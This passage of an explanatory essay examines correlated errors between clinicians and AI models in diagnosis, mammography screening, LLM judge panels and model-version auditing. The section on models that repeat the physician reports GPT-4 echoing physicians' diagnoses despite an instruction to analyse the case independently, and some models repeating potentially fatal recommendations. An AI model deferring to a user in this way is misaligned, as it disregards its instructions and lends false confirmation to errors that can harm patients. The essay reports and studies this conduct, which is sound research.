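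| A machine that finds all cancers equally hard | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| A machine that misses only cancers that are easy for people | 20 | 0 | 2 |

All three would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test, although the last leaves only a quarter as many joint misses as the first. Justifying a machine as a second reader therefore requires evidence both that it is accurate and that it tends to miss different cases than a person does.

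### Programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

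Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests, given their individual failure rates. They failed together on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie in a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

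Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one fairly small problem. They concluded only that a system of separate versions may be less reliable than the multiplication suggests, not that separate versions are useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 69 attempts combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 opening tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same test in 429 of the million tests, against about 115 expected by chance. Using a different programming language often made no difference. When two programs in different languages both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same tests in more than half of cases.

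Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required each program to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. But more than half of all the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which the other two members of a group could easily outvote. Voting couldn't remove the fault that many programs shared, which came from a common misunderstanding. About a third of the possible groups of three still failed on some tests, with an average of about 416 failures each.

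### Physicians and language models

Programmers and AI agents that learned from people's code might be expected to share mistakes, but physicians and language models have less in common. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors. The physicians gave 40,762 responses, each with one or more possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses for each case. All five models are now well behind the best available.

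The correct diagnosis was missing from 34% to 54% of the models' lists, depending on the model. In those cases, individual physicians still named it 30% to 38% of the time, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

This is useful, but the errors weren't independent, evidently because some cases were hard for both physicians and models. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they did considerably worse than usual on the cases that a model missed. For the most accurate model, the figures imply that it and a physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent.

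The physicians and models differed more in which wrong answers they gave. When two models were both wrong, they put the same wrong diagnosis first more often than a physician and a model did. Whether this matters depends on the task. In breast screening, a cancer that both readers miss never reaches arbitration. When there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, two readers can both be wrong and still disagree, which can send the case to arbitration.

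When Zöller and colleagues combined the lists, adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the result more than adding another physician did. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved the result slightly. These gains are probably the most a hospital would see. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases over routine and very rare ones. The physicians and models also worked separately, whereas on a ward one would usually see the other's answer.

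Better models should reduce the number of cases both readers miss, however much their errors overlap, because that number can't exceed what the better reader misses. If a model missed 5% of diagnoses, the model and a physician could both miss at most 5%. The overlap in their errors determines how much of that 5% the physician would catch.

### Machines that check machines

Having a second model check the first is cheaper than employing a person, and many companies already do it. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

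When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it was 42% against 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But the overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this trend has continued, today's best models may be worse at checking one another than their accuracy suggests.

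Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli summarises the overlap with a standard formula:

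effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here, k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Correlation is covariance scaled to run from −1 to 1, and it is 0 for independent errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, adding judges with that correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. The overlap may look worse than it is, because Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. Those people were divided on some pairs, so an answer marked wrong for several judges could be a reasonable minority opinion.

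The panel barely matched its best member on this test, and its best member beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points on two others. Voting can disappoint partly because it raises the error rate on the hardest cases. If three judges each have a 60% chance of getting a case wrong, the majority gets it wrong about 65% of the time.

Figures for pairs of models can also understate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs had predicted less than half that, 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. On those problems, a company choosing among these models' answers would have no correct one to choose, however many of the models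 it used.

A common remedy is to choose the checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 openly available models that judged whether statements were true. They took verdicts from the models' written answers and from probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, so there was no gain.

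The joint-miss formula helps to explain why the gain was so small. If two readers miss shares p and q of cases, and r is the correlation between their errors, the formula becomes:

chance that both miss = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose two models each miss 20% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same case 4% of the time, but a correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 but using models that each miss only 15% reduces the rate to 6.8%. A hospital choosing a checker should therefore be reluctant to give up much accuracy to get a different supplier.

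Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require the right answers. They present each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. A hospital could do the same with statements about whether a patient is still taking a drug. The check misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and these were common. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the data.

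### A paired-error audit

A hospital can't look up the covariance between its own doctors and a particular model, so it would have to measure it. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a way to do this before the hospital starts using the model. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, then compares both answers with a reference standard it chose in advance. Each case goes into one of four groups. The figures here come from their invented example of 1,000 cases.

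| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 80 + 15 = 95 cases, or 9.5%, and the model in 60 + 15 = 75, or 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases. The observed 1.5% is 2.1 times as high. The difference between the observed and expected rates, about 0.79 percentage points, is the covariance, and the correlation is about 0.10. Even a weak correlation can double the number of shared errors when errors are rare.

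Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set a limit on shared errors in advance, such as 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. In this example, the limit would be 0.855% of cases. The model fails because the entire 95% confidence interval for its shared errors, 0.9% to 2.5%, is above that limit.

A model whose errors were independent would also nearly always fail. The hospital needs the whole confidence interval to be below the limit, because a lucky sample could hide a high rate. With 1,000 cases, that allows at most two shared errors, but independent errors would produce about seven. According to the paper, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of this size. With 20,000 cases it would pass 60%, so even then the hospital would often have to collect more cases or restrict the model's use. If an expert needed ten minutes to settle the correct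 answer for each case, 20,000 cases would take more than 3,300 hours.

Serious errors are rarer still. If about 1% of cases involve serious harm, an audit of 1,000 cases would include about ten of them. Amoei and colleagues want a stricter limit for these cases, but ten are far too few to show whether a model meets it.

Used alone, the limit is also a poor guide to how many of the clinicians' errors a model could help a hospital catch. In the example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians get wrong, so it could help to catch 84% of their errors, compared with 92.5% if its errors were independent of theirs. A far less accurate model, wrong in 30% of cases but with independent errors, would meet the limit, yet it would share nearly twice as many errors with the clinicians, at 2.85% of all cases. Amoei and colleagues partly guard against this by also requiring the model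 to be accurate enough.

A hospital could instead estimate the share of its clinicians' errors that the model would catch, and 1,000 cases are enough for a useful estimate. With 80 of 95 errors caught, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 90%. This wouldn't establish independence, but it would help the hospital work out how many errors would reach patients. The estimate would still be optimistic, because it assumes that someone recognises the model's answer as the right one. Under the paper's proposal, an independent second clinician would settle all 140 cases in which only the model or only the first clinician was right, including 60 in which the model was wrong.

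The four groups also don't distinguish shared errors in which the clinician and the model gave the same wrong diagnosis from those in which they gave different ones. If they gave different wrong diagnoses in 10 of the 15 shared errors, those 10 cases would go to the second clinician too, and only 5 would pass unnoticed. A hospital that audits a diagnostic model should count the two kinds separately.

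Amoei and colleagues know of no published report of these four numbers for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. They haven't measured whether errors stay independent once clinicians work with the model, and they recommend repeating the audit under those conditions. The audit is possible only where someone can establish the right answer. For mammography, they cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

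## What happens when one of the two readers is a machine?

A paired-error audit tests a clinician and a model separately. In practice, one usually sees the other's answer, and somebody has to decide what to do when the answers differ. Breast screening is the best-tested case, because clinics already had two readers and an arbitration step, and follow-up eventually shows which women had cancer.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

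*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes the Swedish trial MASAI, in which an AI program decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The program gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw marks on the areas the program rated as suspicious. Clinics recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the radiologist saw an obvious false alarm.

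The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this kind of screening or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years. They are screening's closest equivalent to a count of uncaught errors, although some of the tumours were probably invisible when the women had their mammograms. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 with double reading (about 93 women).

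MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, like the two national trials of duty-hour rules. It had to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the upper limit fell just inside the margin. Because that range includes no difference, the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. The data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%, or about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

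Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity can rise because screening misses fewer harmful cancers or because it finds extra ones that would never have caused harm. The improvement was in invasive cancers, not in the very early kind that may never become dangerous, so extra harmless cancers are a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

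AI also reduced the radiologists' work. If exactly a tenth of the mammograms had scored 10, 100 women would have needed 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. Across the triage systems that Sossavi, Roy and Molière reviewed, including an early analysis of MASAI, initial readings fell by 44% to 70%.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that a clinic can have one radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms without a large rise in missed cancers, if a machine selects which mammograms get a single reader. It provides little evidence about whether the machine and the radiologists make independent errors, because the radiologists saw the machine's marks on the riskier mammograms.

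### Replacing the second radiologist

A British study kept the two readings separate. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. It compared the original pair of human readers with the original first reader paired with a Google AI system. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases as they would in a clinic. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall.

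In the table, "before" means that at least one of the two readers wanted a recall.

| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged among 352 cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Flagged among 136 interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Flagged among 235 cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
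| Cleared among 44,879 women without cancer | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The first row is 100% by definition because it covers the cancers that the original process found. The next two rows show what the machine might have added. With AI as the second reader, the pair flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, compared with 21 for two people. After arbitration, 12 remained for the pair with AI and 8 for the two people, which reduced the difference from 23 cancers to 4.

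Overall, the AI arrangement was no worse than two human readers by the study's standard, which allowed a margin of five percentage points. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI arrangement and 48.0% with two human readers. Both figures are low because the count includes cancers that appeared up to three years later. The machine did not lead to notably earlier diagnoses, although its own readings had suggested that it could.

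A study that stops before arbitration can make AI look much better. In a companion paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same AI system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. In their simulation, replacing one reader with AI raised cancer detection by about 18%, counting what the readers flagged before arbitration. In Warren and colleagues' study, after real arbitrators had made their decisions, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

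Extra arbitration offset part of the saved work. The number of ordinary human readings fell by 46%, allowing for the women whose images the AI couldn't process. Arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall and by 142% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed, the two centres would still save 44% and 36% of their reading time.

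### Why arbitrators overruled correct warnings

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, meaning recalls of women who did have cancer or developed it during follow-up. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

When arbitrators overruled the machine, they were right far more often than they were wrong. They cleared 2,307 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. Including the 93 women with cancer, they overruled 2,400 recalls, of which about one in 26 involved a cancer. Among the women recalled after arbitration under the AI arrangement, one in five had cancer. This suggests the arbitrators sorted the cases well. Recalling everyone the machine flagged would have meant testing about 25 healthy women for each additional cancer, even if those tests found every cancer.

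Some of the 93 recalls counted as correct even though the AI had marked the wrong place. This happened in 36 of the 84 cases for which experts had recorded the cancer's position. An arbitrator who looked at the marked area and saw nothing suspicious had a good reason to reject the recall. In 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas, which may have distracted the arbitrators or made the warning look unreliable. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only one.

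Arbitrators could also look at any earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arrangement. Comparing the images normally helps, because a patch that has looked the same for three years is usually less worrying than a new one. But the comparison can also make a slow-growing cancer look harmless.

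A more general problem doesn't show up in the two readers' accuracy figures. A cancer that is hard for the first reader to see will probably be hard for the arbitrators to see too. So the arbitrators may make much the same errors as the first reader, even when the machine makes different ones. Arbitration then removes many false alarms, but also the correct warnings that made the machine worth adding.

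### How second readers treat a machine's opinion

When a radiologist can see the first reader's marks, it may matter whether a person or a machine made them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on cases from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. The study randomly varied, for each case, whether the first reading came from AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which. The second readers had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors.

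The second readers' final decisions were less accurate when the machine read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. But when Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a machine. The second readers were more willing to overturn the machine's mistakes, especially its false alarms. Telling them that the first reader was a machine raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

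The same scepticism also led second readers to dismiss correct warnings of cancer. They received 316 and dismissed 13, all from the machine. If about half of the 316 came from the machine, as the random assignment would suggest, they dismissed roughly 8% of its correct warnings. Most of the 13 cancers were small or subtle. Hiding the machine's identity didn't seem to prevent the dismissals, since six of the 13 happened when the second reader didn't know whether the first reader was human, but these numbers are tiny.

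The second readers were much less help when the first reader had missed a cancer, finding it in only 20 of 52 readings. They found so few even though they were probably unusually alert, since more than a third of the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

Other radiologists have been far too trusting. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built their trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

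The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Dratsch and colleagues' readers first watched the system succeed ten times in a row, whereas Sossavi and colleagues' readers knew in advance roughly how often theirs failed. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a third study, in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI too little weight. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, yet on average they did no better with its help than without it.

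Raising or lowering trust in the model across all cases doesn't solve this. In the invented audit of 1,000 cases by Amoei and colleagues, only the clinicians were wrong in 80 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15. Clinicians who always kept their own answers would make 95 errors, and those who always switched to the model's would make 75. If they switched in half of the disagreements, regardless of which answer was right, they would make 15 + 40 + 30 = 85. To do clearly better than the model alone, they have to recognise which disagreements the model got right. If they chose correctly in three quarters of the 140 disagreements, they would make 15 + 35 = 50 errors.

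### Physicians who receive wrong advice

A physician may find a language model's advice harder to dismiss than a box on an X-ray, because the advice comes in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

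Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 for the diagnosis they ranked first. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to *NEJM Clinician's When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

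This is worrying, since these physicians had more training in AI than most doctors will get. But neither group worked without advice. A physician who spotted an error and ignored the advice would still have missed the help that the other group received. The 14 points therefore combine the harm of following bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial shows that the quality of the advice affected the physicians' answers, but not how much worse they did with bad advice than they would have done alone.

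A small trial of hospital summaries suggests that something similar happens in ordinary work. According to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review, researchers tried an AI tool on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, although senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts. A hospital that judged the tool by how little residents edited its summaries would have concluded that they were better than the physicians' summaries.

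### Models that repeat the physician

The human reader can also influence the machine. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians a customised version of GPT-4 and up to six written cases. Some saw the model's analysis before giving their own. Others answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the model for a second opinion.

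Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who consulted it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians with only conventional resources, who scored 75%. The model alone scored about 90%.

The researchers then noticed that the model's second opinions seemed to repeat the physicians' diagnoses. They took 29 cases from each group and checked whether the model's list of possible diagnoses contained all three that a physician had initially proposed for the same case. It did in 48% of cases (about 14) when the model had seen the physician's answer, and in 3% (about one) when the model had answered first. The sample is small, and the researchers decided on the comparison after seeing the transcripts, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large difference.

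The model did this despite an instruction to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) quotes the instruction. A physician who reads such an analysis may take the agreement as confirmation. If the physician was wrong, the second opinion is worse than none because it makes the error look better supported. Six physicians didn't follow the procedure, and some of them accidentally asked for an independent opinion by pasting in only the case, without their own answers.

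Newer models are less affected by a physician's errors. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight models, with and without a physician's notes. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis and proposed unsuitable next steps, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 30 percentage points less often. The average drop across the 21 versions was 5.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate barely fell.

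Models that resisted wrong diagnoses sometimes still repeated harmful recommendations. Physicians had rated some of the bad next steps as potentially fatal. Averaged over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting 11%. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average rate for these steps across all the models from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the physician was unsure also helped.

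### Who reads first, and who sees what

A hospital that adds a model to its diagnostic work must decide whether the clinician or the model reads each case first, and each order weakens the second opinion in a different way.

| Procedure | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician answers, and the model sees the answer | The model may repeat the clinician's errors | All of the physician's diagnoses reappeared in 48% of cases, against 3%, in Everett and colleagues' trial |
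| The model answers, and the clinician sees the answer | The clinician may follow the model's errors | Wrong suggestions cut radiologists' accuracy sharply in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment |
| Both answer separately, and someone compares the answers | More disagreements to settle | Arbitrations rose by 53% across Warren and colleagues' two centres |

Letting the model go first can help. Everett and colleagues found that physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that mattered most for treatment. When a model is more accurate than the people using it, relying on it improves their average result but makes them less likely to catch its errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more when they saw an AI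 recommendation before forming their own view.

If a hospital wants the model to be a second reader and not just an adviser, the third procedure is the best choice. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians always record their judgment before they see the model's. The hospital should also keep that judgment out of the model's input, for example by using a program that sends only the patient's record. Everett and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore the judgment is not enough. Complete separation is still difficult because the record may contain another doctor's provisional diagnosis.

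Human second readers often aren't independent either. In four of the five British screening services that Kelly and colleagues examined, the second radiologist could see the first one's decision. A machine that reads only the images is therefore more independent than many of the human readers it might replace, and this is one reason to expect it to disagree with the first reader more often.

### Who settles a disagreement

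Separate readings are useful only if the hospital handles disagreements well. Amoei and colleagues propose sending each disagreement to an independent second clinician. This works when that clinician can recognise the right answer once somebody has suggested it, such as a forgotten drug interaction that the clinician can look up.

Arbitration by a third person works less well for a faint cancer, because that person looks at the same image with much the same training. A clinic could instead settle some disagreements with a different test, such as an ultrasound or MRI scan, which doesn't depend on anyone seeing the tumour on the mammogram. Warren and colleagues suggest sending the cases the AI is most confident about straight to recall, and mention extra imaging or earlier follow-up for selected women. At one cancer per 26 overruled recalls, scanning everyone would be expensive, so the clinic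 would need to know whether the AI's score separates the 93 cancers from the 2,307 recalls without cancer. The arbitrators in the study never saw that score, only boxes with no indication of how suspicious each one was.

The MASAI trial took a small step in this direction by making recall the default for the 1% of exams with the highest AI risk scores. Radiologists could still decide against recall if they saw an obvious false alarm, but not just because they couldn't see a cancer. Changing the default is easy and leaves the decision with a person.

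Feedback could also improve arbitrators' judgment. In ordinary screening, a radiologist who overrules a correct warning may never learn of the mistake, because the cancer turns up two or three years later, perhaps at another hospital. Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers the AI's predictions alongside the eventual outcomes. Readers would then learn which kinds of warning to take seriously, instead of trusting or distrusting the AI in general.

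### Do planted errors keep checkers alert?

As a model improves, the people checking it get less practice at finding mistakes. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs, and then miss the few errors it makes. If one discharge summary in 10,000 contained a dangerous error, a doctor checking 50 a day would encounter such an error about once every 200 working days.

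Planting errors can show how many mistakes staff catch, and it would also give them more to find. One planted error a week would give the doctor about 40 for every real one. In *American Banker*'s "Another potential AI problem", the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies plant errors periodically and share the results with the team anonymously. Coney would also rotate the work between teams and appoint a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes that reviewers have missed.

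These ideas are sensible, but Coney offers no trial showing that they raise the share of real errors people catch. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, particularly if the same person writes them all. Qazi and colleagues' trial also suggests that frequent errors alone do not ensure that people catch them. Half of the cases in the group given flawed advice contained an error, and those physicians still did much worse than the group given correct advice. However, nobody told them during the test which advice had been wrong, whereas Coney's reviewers would learn how they had done.

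A hospital could test the idea by planting errors in summaries on some wards but not others, then checking a random sample from both groups for real errors that doctors missed. It would have to give doctors time to check and remove every planted error before a summary left the hospital. American Banker describes a possible case in which a model prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them. Few hospitals would pay for that much checking, and a doctor with only two minutes may miss both planted and real errors.

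## Can knowledge of machine errors keep up with new models?

A doctor who checks a model's discharge summaries every day learns what the model tends to get wrong. When the hospital installs a new version, some of that knowledge goes out of date, and nobody can tell the doctor which part. Knowledge of human error lasts much longer. Pilots who lose their place skip steps today much as they did in 1935, so a checklist that suited one generation of pilots still suits the next.

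An update can do harm even when the new model makes fewer errors. Suppose the old version makes 4 errors per 1,000 summaries and staff, who know its habits, catch 75% of them, so 1 error per 1,000 gets through. The new version makes only 2 errors per 1,000, but they look unfamiliar and staff catch just 25% of them, so 1.5 per 1,000 get through. With these invented figures, the update helps patients only if staff catch more than half of the new errors.

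### What three months of checking can show

If a model fails at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a simple approximation, known as the rule of three:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases would be less than 5%.

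Suppose a hospital checks 500 cases a month and gets a new model version every three months. It can check 1,500 cases per version. If it finds no failures, it can show that the version fails in no more than about 1 case in 500, but by then the next version is arriving. A single failure raises that bound to about 1 in 316.

| Cases without a failure | How the hospital gets them | Upper bound on the failure rate |
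|---|---|---|
| 500 | One month | 1 in 167 |
| 1,500 | The whole life of one version | 1 in 500 |
| 6,000 | One year and four versions | 1 in 2,000 |
| 30,000 | Twenty hospitals with the same version for three months | 1 in 10,000 |

Three months is enough for some decisions. The oncologist in the earlier example left 5 errors per 1,000 uncaught, and 600 cases without an uncaught error would be enough to show that a machine does no worse. The hospital could check that many in about five weeks. But to rule out a fatal error that happens once in 10,000 cases, the hospital would need to check 30,000, which would take five years and span twenty versions.

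The bound in the third row combines four versions, so it applies to their average, and the newest version could be much worse than the other three. The last row avoids this problem only if all twenty hospitals use the same version with the same settings, treat similar patients and count failures in the same way.

A hospital can also run a new version of a machine on 30,000 old cases before using it on any patient, which would be impossible with a new doctor. If somebody has already established the right answers, the hospital has its bound of 1 in 10,000 on the first day. However, the old cases have to resemble future ones, and the developer must not have trained the model on them. The test also doesn't measure the catch rate, only the error rate.

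### A certificate for each version

*Bounding the Black Box*, which called on regulators to set acceptable failure rates, also proposes a way to test models against them. The regulator would first fix two things: the highest acceptable probability of failure, and the range of variation in the input that the model must cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens for a camera in a car. The developer or an outside body would then test the model in several steps:

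- Take a picture that the model classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies within the permitted range.
- For each copy, record the highest confidence that the model gives to any wrong answer.
- Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
- Use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
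- Repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The model passes if the final figure is no higher than the regulator's limit. The rule of three uses only whether each case failed, whereas this method also uses how close the model came to failing. Because the test is automatic and needs no access to the model's inner workings, an outside body could repeat it for every new version. Under the paper's proposal, any material update or change of use would require a new certificate.

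The certificate is reliable only if the scores follow the bell curve, the samples are representative, and conditions in use stay within the range tested. If the random samples miss a narrow set of conditions in which the model fails catastrophically, the model will be wrongly certified.

Language models are a particular problem because their scores often didn't follow the curve when researchers altered single letters to imitate typing errors. In one check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact results, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Typing errors are also a small part of what varies between patients' records, so a model that copes with every misspelling of "warfarin" might still overlook that the ward had stopped the drug.

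The margin for sampling error is expensive too. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form requires

n = ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ (2 × margin²)

samples, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. To certify a failure rate of 1 in 500 with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 375,000 pictures even if the estimated rate were zero. The rule of three needs 1,500. The paper's worked example is an automatic braking system with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion. At 99% confidence, that would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, or some 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. The paper admits that these bounds are very conservative, and it didn't run the test on a real braking system. The proposal seems most useful for image systems with modest limits, and least useful for a language model that writes discharge summaries.

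### How aviation learns from near misses

A long run without a failure can put an upper limit on how often failures are likely to happen, but it doesn't show how one would happen, as a near miss can. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had taken the controller's clearance for the approach as permission to descend at once. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

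The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what happened. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, call the reporter if they need more detail, then remove anything that could identify the people involved. They alert whoever can fix the hazard and add the anonymous report to a public database. In return, the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, unless they involve an accident or a crime.

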